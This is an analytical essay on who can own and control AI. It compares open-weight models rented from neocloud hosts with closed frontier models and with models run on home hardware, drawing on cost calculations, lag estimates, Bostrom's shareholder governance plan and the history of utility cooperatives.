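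People who could never run such models on their own hardware can use them through neoclouds, which are data centre companies that rent out AI chips or run open-weight models for customers but aren't frontier labs. To offer a model, a neocloud downloads the weights, spreads them over many chips, tunes the software that divides the work between the chips, and sells access by the token. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes these hosts from resellers, which only pass requests on to somebody else's machines. More than ten companies offered Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and several ran it on their own chips, in which case Moonshot doesn't pay for the inference.

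The business is already large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of these hosts, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, about twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. A host with that many customers can fill its batches and keep its chips busy, so it gets most of the savings of central machines without owning a model.

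Thomas Hegghammer, an academic who works with sensitive material such as jihadi propaganda, bought two graphics cards in 2024 to run models at home but now rents instead. Hegghammer (2026) reports in *Are local LLMs worth it?* that in October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open-weight model he used for almost everything, cost $0.26 per task, while Claude Fable cost $7.63, about 30 times as much.

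That comparison is between a cheap open-weight model and one of the most expensive closed ones. The price gap is much smaller among the strongest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Many firms don't need the strongest model for routine work. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to end up handling 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. At Hegghammer's prices, if a hundred tasks were split that way, the 95 on the open-weight model would cost about $25 and the five on the closed model about $38. The closed provider would still collect about 60% of the money, so open-weight models could take over most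 of the work while closed providers keep much of the income.

### What the customer controls

A neocloud customer chooses both the model and the host, and can change either. If the host withdraws a model or raises its price, the customer can run the same model on another host. An accounting firm that has fitted its procedures to an open-weight model keeps most of that investment when it changes hosts, so the host has little chance to exploit the firm.

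The customer's requests still go to the host's machine. Hegghammer uses TensorX, a European host, for taxes, emails and a diary. TensorX promises not to store conversations or train on them, but this protection is contractual, and Hegghammer accepts that running a model on one's own hardware would be safer. Customers can, however, choose a host with better privacy terms and keep the same model, which is impossible when only the developer serves it.

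Competition between hosts should push prices down to the cost of running the model, but there was little clear sign of this with Kimi K3. Moonshot charged about $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, and Together AI, Modal and other hosts charged nearly the same, although their costs must differ. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price. Royalties may partly explain it, since Moonshot has been asking large hosts for up to 30% of what they earn from its model. At the full 30%, a host charging $15 for output would owe Moonshot $4.50, a cost that competition between hosts could not remove.

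Choosing a model for each task also takes knowledge that most customers lack. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating the choice. "Judge" models would assess how well other models do different tasks, and a "router" would send each request to the model that suits it best. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that sells routing. A router would make it easier to use many small developers' models, but whoever ran it would decide which developers got the business, much as a search company decides which shops people find.

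Computing capacity and the development of open models both remain concentrated. Hosts need chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The weights come from a small number of developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites the model library Hugging Face. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but no plausible correction would show use spread evenly across hundreds of suppliers.

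### How far open-weight models lag

Renting an open-weight model usually means accepting an older level of ability. The size of the gap depends on how one measures it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured on a release day therefore understates how far behind open-weight models are between releases.

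Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Its index has a margin of error, so it recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This generous test gives an average lag of four months. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

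For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* scored models on a separate Epoch AI index in October 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks.

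| Estimate | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, generous test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

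All the general figures for the lag are probably too low. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier is further ahead than any public comparison shows.

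It is harder to say whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each one, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous era to match the era's first leading closed model. In the latest era, an open-weight model took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But the average gap measured by Epoch AI grew from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found a narrower gap in cybersecurity than it had measured for models from 2025.

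The first two findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to reach a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI measures how far they trail a frontier that keeps moving. OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, so an open-weight developer can reach last winter's level faster than ever without narrowing the gap.

Test scores also don't measure everything customers pay for. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects this to divide the market, with closed models keeping customers whose problems change from hour to hour and open-weight models taking over repetitive jobs, where a firm can check once that the model works.

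### Why the supply could dry up

This arrangement depends on a few developers giving away models that are expensive to build. Dina (2026) points out in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that these developers earn almost nothing when other companies host their models. Lambert thinks demand for open-weight models has little effect on the supply, which depends on whether some business strategy can pay for them. In mid-2026 Lambert expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of the year, with weaker models following three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong showing in November doesn't refute that, because on Lambert's timeline the weaker models would appear in 2027.

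Developers have had other reasons to publish. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers it couldn't (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). An open release also attracts investors and staff. But these benefits are largest for a company that is short of chips and not yet well known, so a successful developer has less reason to keep publishing.

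Several Chinese developers now charge large hosts instead. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its total revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. Firms that use the model internally owe nothing. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) shows that a start-up earning $19 million entirely from hosting models pays nothing, while a giant cloud company may owe money from the first day it offers Kimi. Alibaba put a similar condition on its largest Qwen3.8 model but not on a smaller one. DeepSeek kept a permissive licence for V4-Pro but raised its own peak-hour prices by 350%.

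*Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Amazon had added Kimi K3 to its Bedrock service and was paying Moonshot royalties from the revenue. Royalties give model developers a weaker version of Ford's motive for spreading cars. Developers earn more when more people use their weights on rented machines, but not when people run copies at home. The sums are probably small so far. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, took in about $7.7 million in 2025 and would have fallen below Moonshot's threshold.

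Governments could also stop the release of open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could do this, but thinks it has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Open models bring Chinese technology users and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might change the policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely.

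Lambert replies to both worries that somebody else would step in. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of people, so a government or a group of companies that didn't want to depend on one supplier could pay for it. Amazon, which published Ergo's weights in December 2026, rents out computing, so it can profit from a free model that brings customers to its data centres. That motive is more likely to last than a start-up's wish for attention. Lambert's argument is persuasive for models somewhat behind the frontier but less so for the very best ones, whose training costs keep rising.

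Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If no developer had published a better model after Kimi K3.1 Pro, its users would have kept everything it could do in November 2026, but a year later it would have been about 14 months behind the best models instead of two. The wider gap would matter to a firm that competes on the quality of its software, though hardly to one that uses the model to sort invoices.

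### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a plan in which one or a few companies would build and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy. People all over the world would own the companies' shares.

In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company sells shares to the public, to foreign governments and to funds that invest on behalf of countries. Each country might own shares up to a high limit, such as 20%. Charities would ideally own a significant part. The American government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company might also spread its data centres over several countries, which would make them harder to seize.

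Bostrom gives three reasons for the plan. Property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution that governments would have to invent for AGI. Powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend the company's independence, and a rival country that can invest may feel less need to race. The plan could also start at once, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

Bostrom also argues that ownership through company shares would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Both numbers describe extreme inequality, and the ranking depends on counting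 the whole world. Among Americans alone, equal stakes would give a coefficient of 0, whereas the richest 1% own 54% of American-held shares. The argument works for a Brazilian or a Kenyan with savings, but it gives a poor American no reason to prefer shares to a public project, except for the taxes the company would pay.

### Power companies that their customers own

Electric utilities are another way to combine a central plant with many owners. In 2017, according to federal statistics, investor-owned utilities served about 72% of American electricity customers. About 2,000 public utilities, most of them owned by towns and cities, served about 15%, or 24 million customers, and just over 800 cooperatives served about 13%, or 20 million. Each customer is a household or business with its own account, so the number of people served is larger.

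Most of these utilities are small. Public ones average about 12,000 customers and cooperatives about 24,000, compared with about 650,000 for investor-owned ones. They survive partly because they don't have to generate their own power. Many run only the local wires and buy power from larger producers or from generating companies that several cooperatives own together.

The rural cooperatives began because private companies thought lines to scattered farms would be unprofitable. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a utility. The federal government then offered cheap loans, farmers formed cooperatives to borrow the money and build the lines, and within 20 years nearly all farms had power. AI has no such gap in service, since a farm with an internet connection can subscribe on the same terms as a city office. People who founded an AI cooperative would want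 control or privacy, and those are weaker motives than the need for electricity.

But such a cooperative would be cheap to start. It could rent chips from a neocloud and run an open-weight model on them, as a rural electric cooperative buys power from someone else's plant. Its members could vote on what records it kept and when it changed models, though they would have no say over what the next model was like.

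### What a small shareholder controls

Cooperatives usually give each member one vote. Companies give votes to shares, and often more to some shares than to others. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose the company issues them in these invented numbers:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 1 | 90.8% | 33.3% |
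| B | 100 million | 10 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

If the company pays out $100 billion in a year, someone with ten class A shares receives about $908 and has one vote in 300 million. The founders, who might hold class C shares, receive a thousandth of the profits and need only a quarter of everyone else's votes for a majority. A country that owned 20% of the shares, all class A, would have about 7% of the votes. Bostrom meant the vote counts only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But real companies have similar arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta and has about 60% of the votes.

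Most small investors don't vote, because they own shares through a fund that votes for them. Bostrom notes that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in large American companies, and compares them to elected representatives. The comparison is generous, because savers choose a fund mainly for its fees and returns, and few know how it votes.

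A shareholder's interests also differ from a customer's. Suppose the company has 100 million subscribers and charges each of them $2 more a month. It earns another $2.4 billion a year. The owner of ten shares gets about $22 of that, but pays an extra $24 if they also subscribe. A subscriber with no shares pays more and gets nothing back, while an investor with a thousand shares gains over $2,000. In a cooperative, any surplus belongs to the customers in proportion to what they bought, so the owners as a group can't profit by overcharging themselves.

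Even so, cooperative members seldom use their power. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for community ownership, reported in 2016 that fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections at more than 70% of American electric cooperatives. But their votes can still matter when a cooperative is badly run. At Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, members sued over lavish spending and a board that in effect chose its own successors, and they won contested elections. Small shareholders can't do that in a company with a controlling founder, however angry they are.

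The problem gets worse if AI advances very fast, in which case Bostrom expects much to depend on the judgement of the particular people in key positions. Shareholders elect a board once a year and may learn of a decision long after it has taken effect. Someone who buys ten shares gets none of the four rights over an AI system: to switch it off, change it, read its records and set its price.

Bostrom's best answer is to pool shares. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide democratically how to vote the shares. Norway's state fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of some 5.5 million people, and it publishes how it votes. The fund has more influence than any of those people would have alone, but Meta's founder can still outvote it and every other shareholder combined.

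## Whether machines that people own can run good enough models

Someone who runs an AI model on their own machine holds the four rights that a small shareholder lacks. Distributed ownership can become common only if many people can afford a machine that runs a model good enough for the work they want done. Home models don't have to catch up with the frontier for this to happen, since personal computers replaced time-sharing without ever matching the largest mainframes.

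In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights that fits on a well-equipped desktop. After using it for most of a day, the technology writer Mark Pesce judged in *AI Comes Home* that it roughly equalled a frontier model released six months earlier. Hegghammer, the academic who went back to renting, has the same model at home but almost never uses it.

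### What limits a home machine

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, which sits on the graphics card or, in a Mac, serves the whole machine. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so Qwen3.8-27B needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 54 gigabytes (GB), of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has only 32 GB.

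Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while four bits can represent only 16. At four bits, the software typically records the range covered by each small group of weights, then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 steps within that range. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model at home, recommends rather more memory than the formula gives, because the software needs working space and keeps some weights at higher precision.

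| Bits per weight | Weights alone | Memory Unsloth recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 11–13 GB |

Long conversations also take up memory. The model keeps a record of every token so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it writes another. According to Qwen's published specifications, 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a record that grows with the conversation. Each of the 16 stores four pairs of lists per token, with 256 numbers in each list. At two bytes per number, this is 16 × 4 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore takes about 2 GB. One that fills the model's normal limit of 262,144 tokens takes about 17 GB, as much as the 4-bit model itself. An agent reading through someone's files can reach that limit quickly.

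Rounding the weights makes the model slightly worse. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time the number of bits was halved, from 16 to 8 and from 8 to 4. On one set of graduate-level questions, a model with 14 billion weights dropped from 54.5% to 49.0% at 4 bits. That was still slightly better than the 48.5% scored by an uncompressed model from the same family with 4 billion weights, which needs more memory. Buyers with limited memory are usually better off with a large model at 4 bits than a small one at 16. Rounding below 4 bits does more damage. Unsloth found that a 9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B gives the same most likely next token as the original only 82.5% of the time. Many of the mismatches will be harmless, but an agent generates thousands of tokens in a single task.

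Better training also lets developers keep fitting more ability into fewer weights. A speaker at an AI Engineer conference used to run Llama 2 on an RTX 3090 gaming card. The same type of card now runs a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, which the speaker rates above a 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 released about a year and a half earlier. That Llama 3 model would need 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight.

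Even when the weights fit, the chip has to read them from memory for every token it writes, which sets a rough limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can fetch each second. Apple's M4 Max, the chip in a high-end Mac, can fetch 546 GB, so with 17 GB of weights it writes at most about 32 tokens a second. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, can fetch 8,000 GB and write at most about 470 tokens a second. Quantisation raises the speed limit as well as saving memory. Without it, the model would write at most 10 tokens a second on the Mac. Some software gets past the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.

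Other models read only part of their weights for each token. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion weights but uses fewer than 20 billion at a time. It runs quickly on a Mac with 128 GB of memory, but the owner still has to buy enough memory to hold all the weights.

A home chip also sits idle most of the time, and when it runs it usually serves one request at a time. Unsloth's figures show how much a data centre gains from batching requests. A B200 running the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B generates 90 tokens a second for a single user. With 64 users it generates 3,048 a second in total, 34 times as many, while each user's speed falls by about half, to 48. Few households have enough simultaneous requests to get a gain this large.

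### How many questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, made the largest attempt so far to measure how much everyday AI use could move to people's own machines. They gave about a million queries to more than 20 local models, which they defined as those using at most 20 billion weights per token. Each query was a single request with no follow-up. Half came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The remainder came from two smaller sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

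The best local model, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better on chat than on the hardest exam questions:

| Set | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat) | 500,000 | 88.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (reasoning) | 500,000 | 64.9% |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12,000 | 80.4% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level exam questions) | 26,500 | 51.5% |

In the study's best-known result, local models could handle 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 48.7% in 2024 and 23.2% in 2023. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the plain average of the four rates in the table, so the two small exam sets count as much as the two large ones. Counting every query equally would give about 76%.

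A model "handled" a query from the three sets with answer keys if it got the right answer. It handled a chat query if another AI model judged its reply at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The leading closed models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the comparison only on the sets with answer keys, where GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Qwen3-235B 71.8%. The chat result therefore shows that a local model can usually match a good data-centre model, but not that it can match the best one.

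Part of the rise between 2023 and 2025 reflects a larger computer, since the 2023 result came from a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and the 2025 result from a Mac with 128 GB. Qwen3-14B, which fits on an ordinary gaming card, scored about 60%. Phones are much further behind. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-weight model answered 38% of a sample of queries correctly and took 37 seconds per query. These results came more often from machines in the $5,000 class than from phones, though Michael Ahn expects everyday AI to run on phones and laptops.

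Always picking the best local model for each query would raise the success rate to 88.7%, but no real system would reach that ceiling, because it requires knowing which model answered correctly. Using many models also gives more chances for a lucky correct answer. Most MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The models did far better than chance, and luck matters less for open-ended questions.

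Investors have drawn conclusions that these numbers don't support. In *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist cites the 88.7% and a 74% cost saving from sending easy queries to local models and hard ones to a data centre. The saving assumes that every query is sorted correctly. More importantly, Saad-Falcon and colleagues priced the local models at what online hosts charge for them, so their figure shows that small models are cheaper to run than large ones but leaves out the cost of buying a computer.

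### From single answers to long tasks

The study hardly tested the kind of work that agents do. An appendix reports what Saad-Falcon and colleagues call a "sanity check" on 245 tasks that involve using tools over many steps. They ran the same open-weight models on a Mac and on a server with eight data-centre chips. The strongest model finished 37.5% of the computer-terminal tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server, but was about 11 times slower on the Mac. This suggests that a model keeps most of its ability when it runs on a home machine. The test doesn't show how local models compare with closed ones on long tasks, because it included no closed models.

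Small differences in reliability matter much more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right does so 90% of the time. Real results are better because agents can correct some of their mistakes, but two models that seem equally good in conversation can still differ greatly as agents.

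In 2024 the academic Hegghammer paid £1,500 for two used RTX 3090 cards with 48 GB of memory between them. The models that fitted on them were useful, but they fell further behind data-centre models in late 2025, when agents became important and many weak models could barely use tools. Qwen3.8-27B is much better. In Hegghammer's view, it is stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and could do about 70% of the tasks Hegghammer uses agents for, at more than 50 tokens a second.

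That 70% is less useful than it sounds, because Hegghammer often can't tell in advance which tasks the home model will do well. Someone who has to check all ten results to find the three bad ones saves little time, and under pressure it is easier to send everything to a stronger model. Hegghammer still uses the home model for long, simple jobs that it is sure to manage, such as finding broken links in an archive of 3,000 notes. The trial covers one careful user with unusual needs, so it can't show how many people would make the same choice. But it does test whether a person who already owns the hardware wants to use it, which the Stanford study couldn't.

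Qwen's own tests are more encouraging. It compared the 27-billion-weight model with Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model from February 2026 that Pesce had in mind:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| Long office tasks (CoWorkBench) | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| Hard questions across many subjects (HLE) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

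Qwen chose the tests and wrote the office one itself. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* warns that a model with good coding scores may still struggle with long sequences of tool calls or changing instructions. The pattern in the table is still plausible. A small model can learn how to operate a computer but has less room to store facts, which may explain why it does worst on the broad test of knowledge. An agent can look up the facts it needs for many tasks.

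### How far home machines lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, a 32-billion-weight model from LG scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was about 7 months on that test and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. Votes are harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, so the 12-month lag is probably closer to what users notice.

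Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, estimates that personal hardware trails data centres by years. The models that run on it can still trail the best ones by only months, because models and hardware improve separately. Apple's M4 Max has about a third of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and a fifteenth that of Nvidia's B200. Data centres also join many chips together to run one model. Home users have kept within a year of the frontier only because developers keep producing small models that match much larger, earlier ones. If that stopped, home AI would improve only as fast as home computers.

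Ahmad Osman predicted that a 32 GB gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and came out in the summer of 2026, so Osman expects such cards to lag a little over a year behind the best open-weight models, which trail the closed frontier. He calls this prediction conservative, and one measure supports him. In August 2026 the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, within a point of GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026). Similar test scores don't establish that the two models are equally useful, however, and Hegghammer regards models of GLM's size as far more powerful.

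### Buying a machine or renting the model

Even someone who can run a good model at home could run the same model on rented chips instead. Pesce tested machines costing between $5,000 and $20,000. Suppose a desktop that runs Qwen3.8-27B well costs $5,000 and lasts three years, which works out to $139 a month. It generates 50 tokens a second and draws 400 watts while working, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

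Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the model's online price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, with an 80% discount on input that the host has recently processed. One host, Doubleword, charges nearly the same for immediate answers, and half as much for output if the customer can wait up to a day.

A light user asks 30 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. That comes to 0.9 million input and 1.8 million output tokens a month, which would cost about $6 on a rented model.

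A heavy user keeps agents busy and gets through 50 million output tokens a month. Agents also read far more than they write, because they go back over their instructions and earlier work at each step. When Artificial Analysis tested the model, it processed 77 input tokens for every output token. If 90% of the input is repeated and gets the discount, each million output tokens costs

77 × (0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $0.50) + $3.00 = $13.78

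The heavy user would therefore pay about $689 a month. The same work would take a home machine about 400 hours, including time to read new input, and use $29 of electricity.

| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the model | $6 | $689 |
| Owning a $2,500 machine | $70 | $98 |
| Owning a $5,000 machine | $140 | $168 |
| Owning a $10,000 machine | $278 | $307 |

As with personal computers and time-sharing, buying is cheaper when

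M/L < u × (r − e)

where M and L are again the machine's price and its life in months, u is the number of output tokens per month in millions, r is the rental cost per million output tokens, including the input that goes with them, and e is the cost of electricity per million. With a $5,000 machine, agent work passes this point at about 10.5 million output tokens a month, when the machine is busy for just under three hours a day. Someone who only asks questions would need to ask more than 800 a day.

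These sums favour owning in one respect, because they leave out the cost of the owner's time. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that local AI moves costs into hardware, memory, energy and management. Two hours a month of updates and repairs, at $30 an hour, would add $60 to every ownership figure in the table, though the heavy user would still save money.

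The calculation overstates the cost of owning for the many people who already have a powerful computer for games or video editing. Their extra cost of running a model is mainly electricity, so the light user in the example would pay about 70 cents a month instead of $6. Personal computers spread partly because one machine could do many jobs, and AI could spread in the same way if ordinary computers came with enough fast memory.

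That has become less likely in the short run, because data centres and households compete for the same memory chips. The market research company IDC says AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than the year before, and sales of phones and PCs to fall. Epoch AI's 2025 price for an RTX 5090 was under $2,500 for the card alone, but a buyer in late 2026 may not be able to get one for that. If the shortage doubled the price of the $5,000 machine, an agent user would have to keep it busy for almost six hours a day to break even.

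A rise in memory prices hurts hosts less than people who run models at home. One copy of the weights in a data centre serves dozens of people at once, while each home needs its own copy, which sits idle for most of the day. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the memory of consumer AI hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, but they warn that higher memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models.

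A bigger problem with the heavy user's saving is that people who rent don't have to rent the same small model. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its index at $3.53 for Qwen3.8-27B, because the model writes so much. Hegghammer instead pays for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at a reported $0.26 per task. The two figures may come from different versions of the index, so the true ratio could be well below 14 to 1. But even if DeepSeek cost a quarter as much as Qwen for the same work, the heavy user's bill would fall to about $172, almost exactly the cost of owning the $5,000 machine, and the user would get a model that Hegghammer prefers.

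Matching that model at home would cost far more. Hegghammer estimates £30,000 to £40,000 for hardware that could run the largest open-weight models, and concludes that private AI would be "reserved for the rich" if it had to run on people's own machines. Small firms are better placed than households. About 27 light users sharing one $5,000 machine would pay roughly what they would pay to rent, if the machine could batch their requests at busy times. Pesce expects businesses to start this way, with one machine per department.

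### Two meanings of "good enough"

Whether home machines are good enough for a job depends on whether the ability it needs stays fixed. Suppose home models always lag the best available model by L months. If a job needs a fixed level of ability, as sorting invoices and translating letters do, a home machine can do it L months after the best model first could, and can keep doing it for as long as the hardware lasts. A longer lag only delays when home machines can start doing the job.

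Other jobs, such as a tenant's dispute with a landlord, depend on how a model compares with someone else's. The relevant gap is F(t) − F(t − L), or roughly g × L if the frontier gains g points of ability a month. If the frontier gains 2 points a month and home models lag by nine months, the gap stays at 18 points even as home models improve.

The gap in ability between the best models and those that run on home machines may have widened. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. If home models stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in ability would have nearly doubled. The same acceleration helps people who need a model for a fixed job, because home machines reach the required level sooner.

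The standard for judging models can change quickly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, level with a closed OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the index with a harder one that includes more demanding office, coding and science tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20. A closed model from the same family scores 34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. The small model's weights haven't changed, so anyone who found it useful in August can still use it for the same work in December.

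People's standards can rise even when they have no rivals. Hegghammer's home model would have been the best in the world two years earlier, but it sits idle because a better one is available for a few cents, even for tasks like tax forms, where Hegghammer isn't competing with anyone. The time-sharing companies of the 1980s couldn't compete with the personal computer in this way, because a larger computer didn't make a spreadsheet any better. For home AI to repeat the personal computer's success, people will have to reach a point where a stronger model makes no difference they care about. That point may be close for some kinds of work, since Hegghammer thinks flagship models are already more than most people need for daily tasks.

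Security threats could keep raising the standard for a good enough model, even for simple errands. An agent that reads its owner's email will also read messages from fraudsters, who can write them with the best models available. A home agent might be able to pay a bill but fail to notice that a much more capable model had forged it.

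## Whether AI moves knowledge and control to the centre

Even if good AI models ran on cheap machines, ownership of other things could still concentrate, because AI may make it profitable to run far more shops, farms and trucks from one office. Economists usually say that one office doesn't run everything because people on the spot know things that central managers can't find out. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested in Project Syndicate in 2023 that AI may weaken this argument. In September 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled when the argument would stop holding, using a café chain as one example.

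### Hayek's "man on the spot"

The argument comes from Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded that a planning board with all the relevant information could work out the best use of a country's resources by logic alone, but argued that no board could ever have that information. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine nobody is using or surplus stock that could cover a shortage. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

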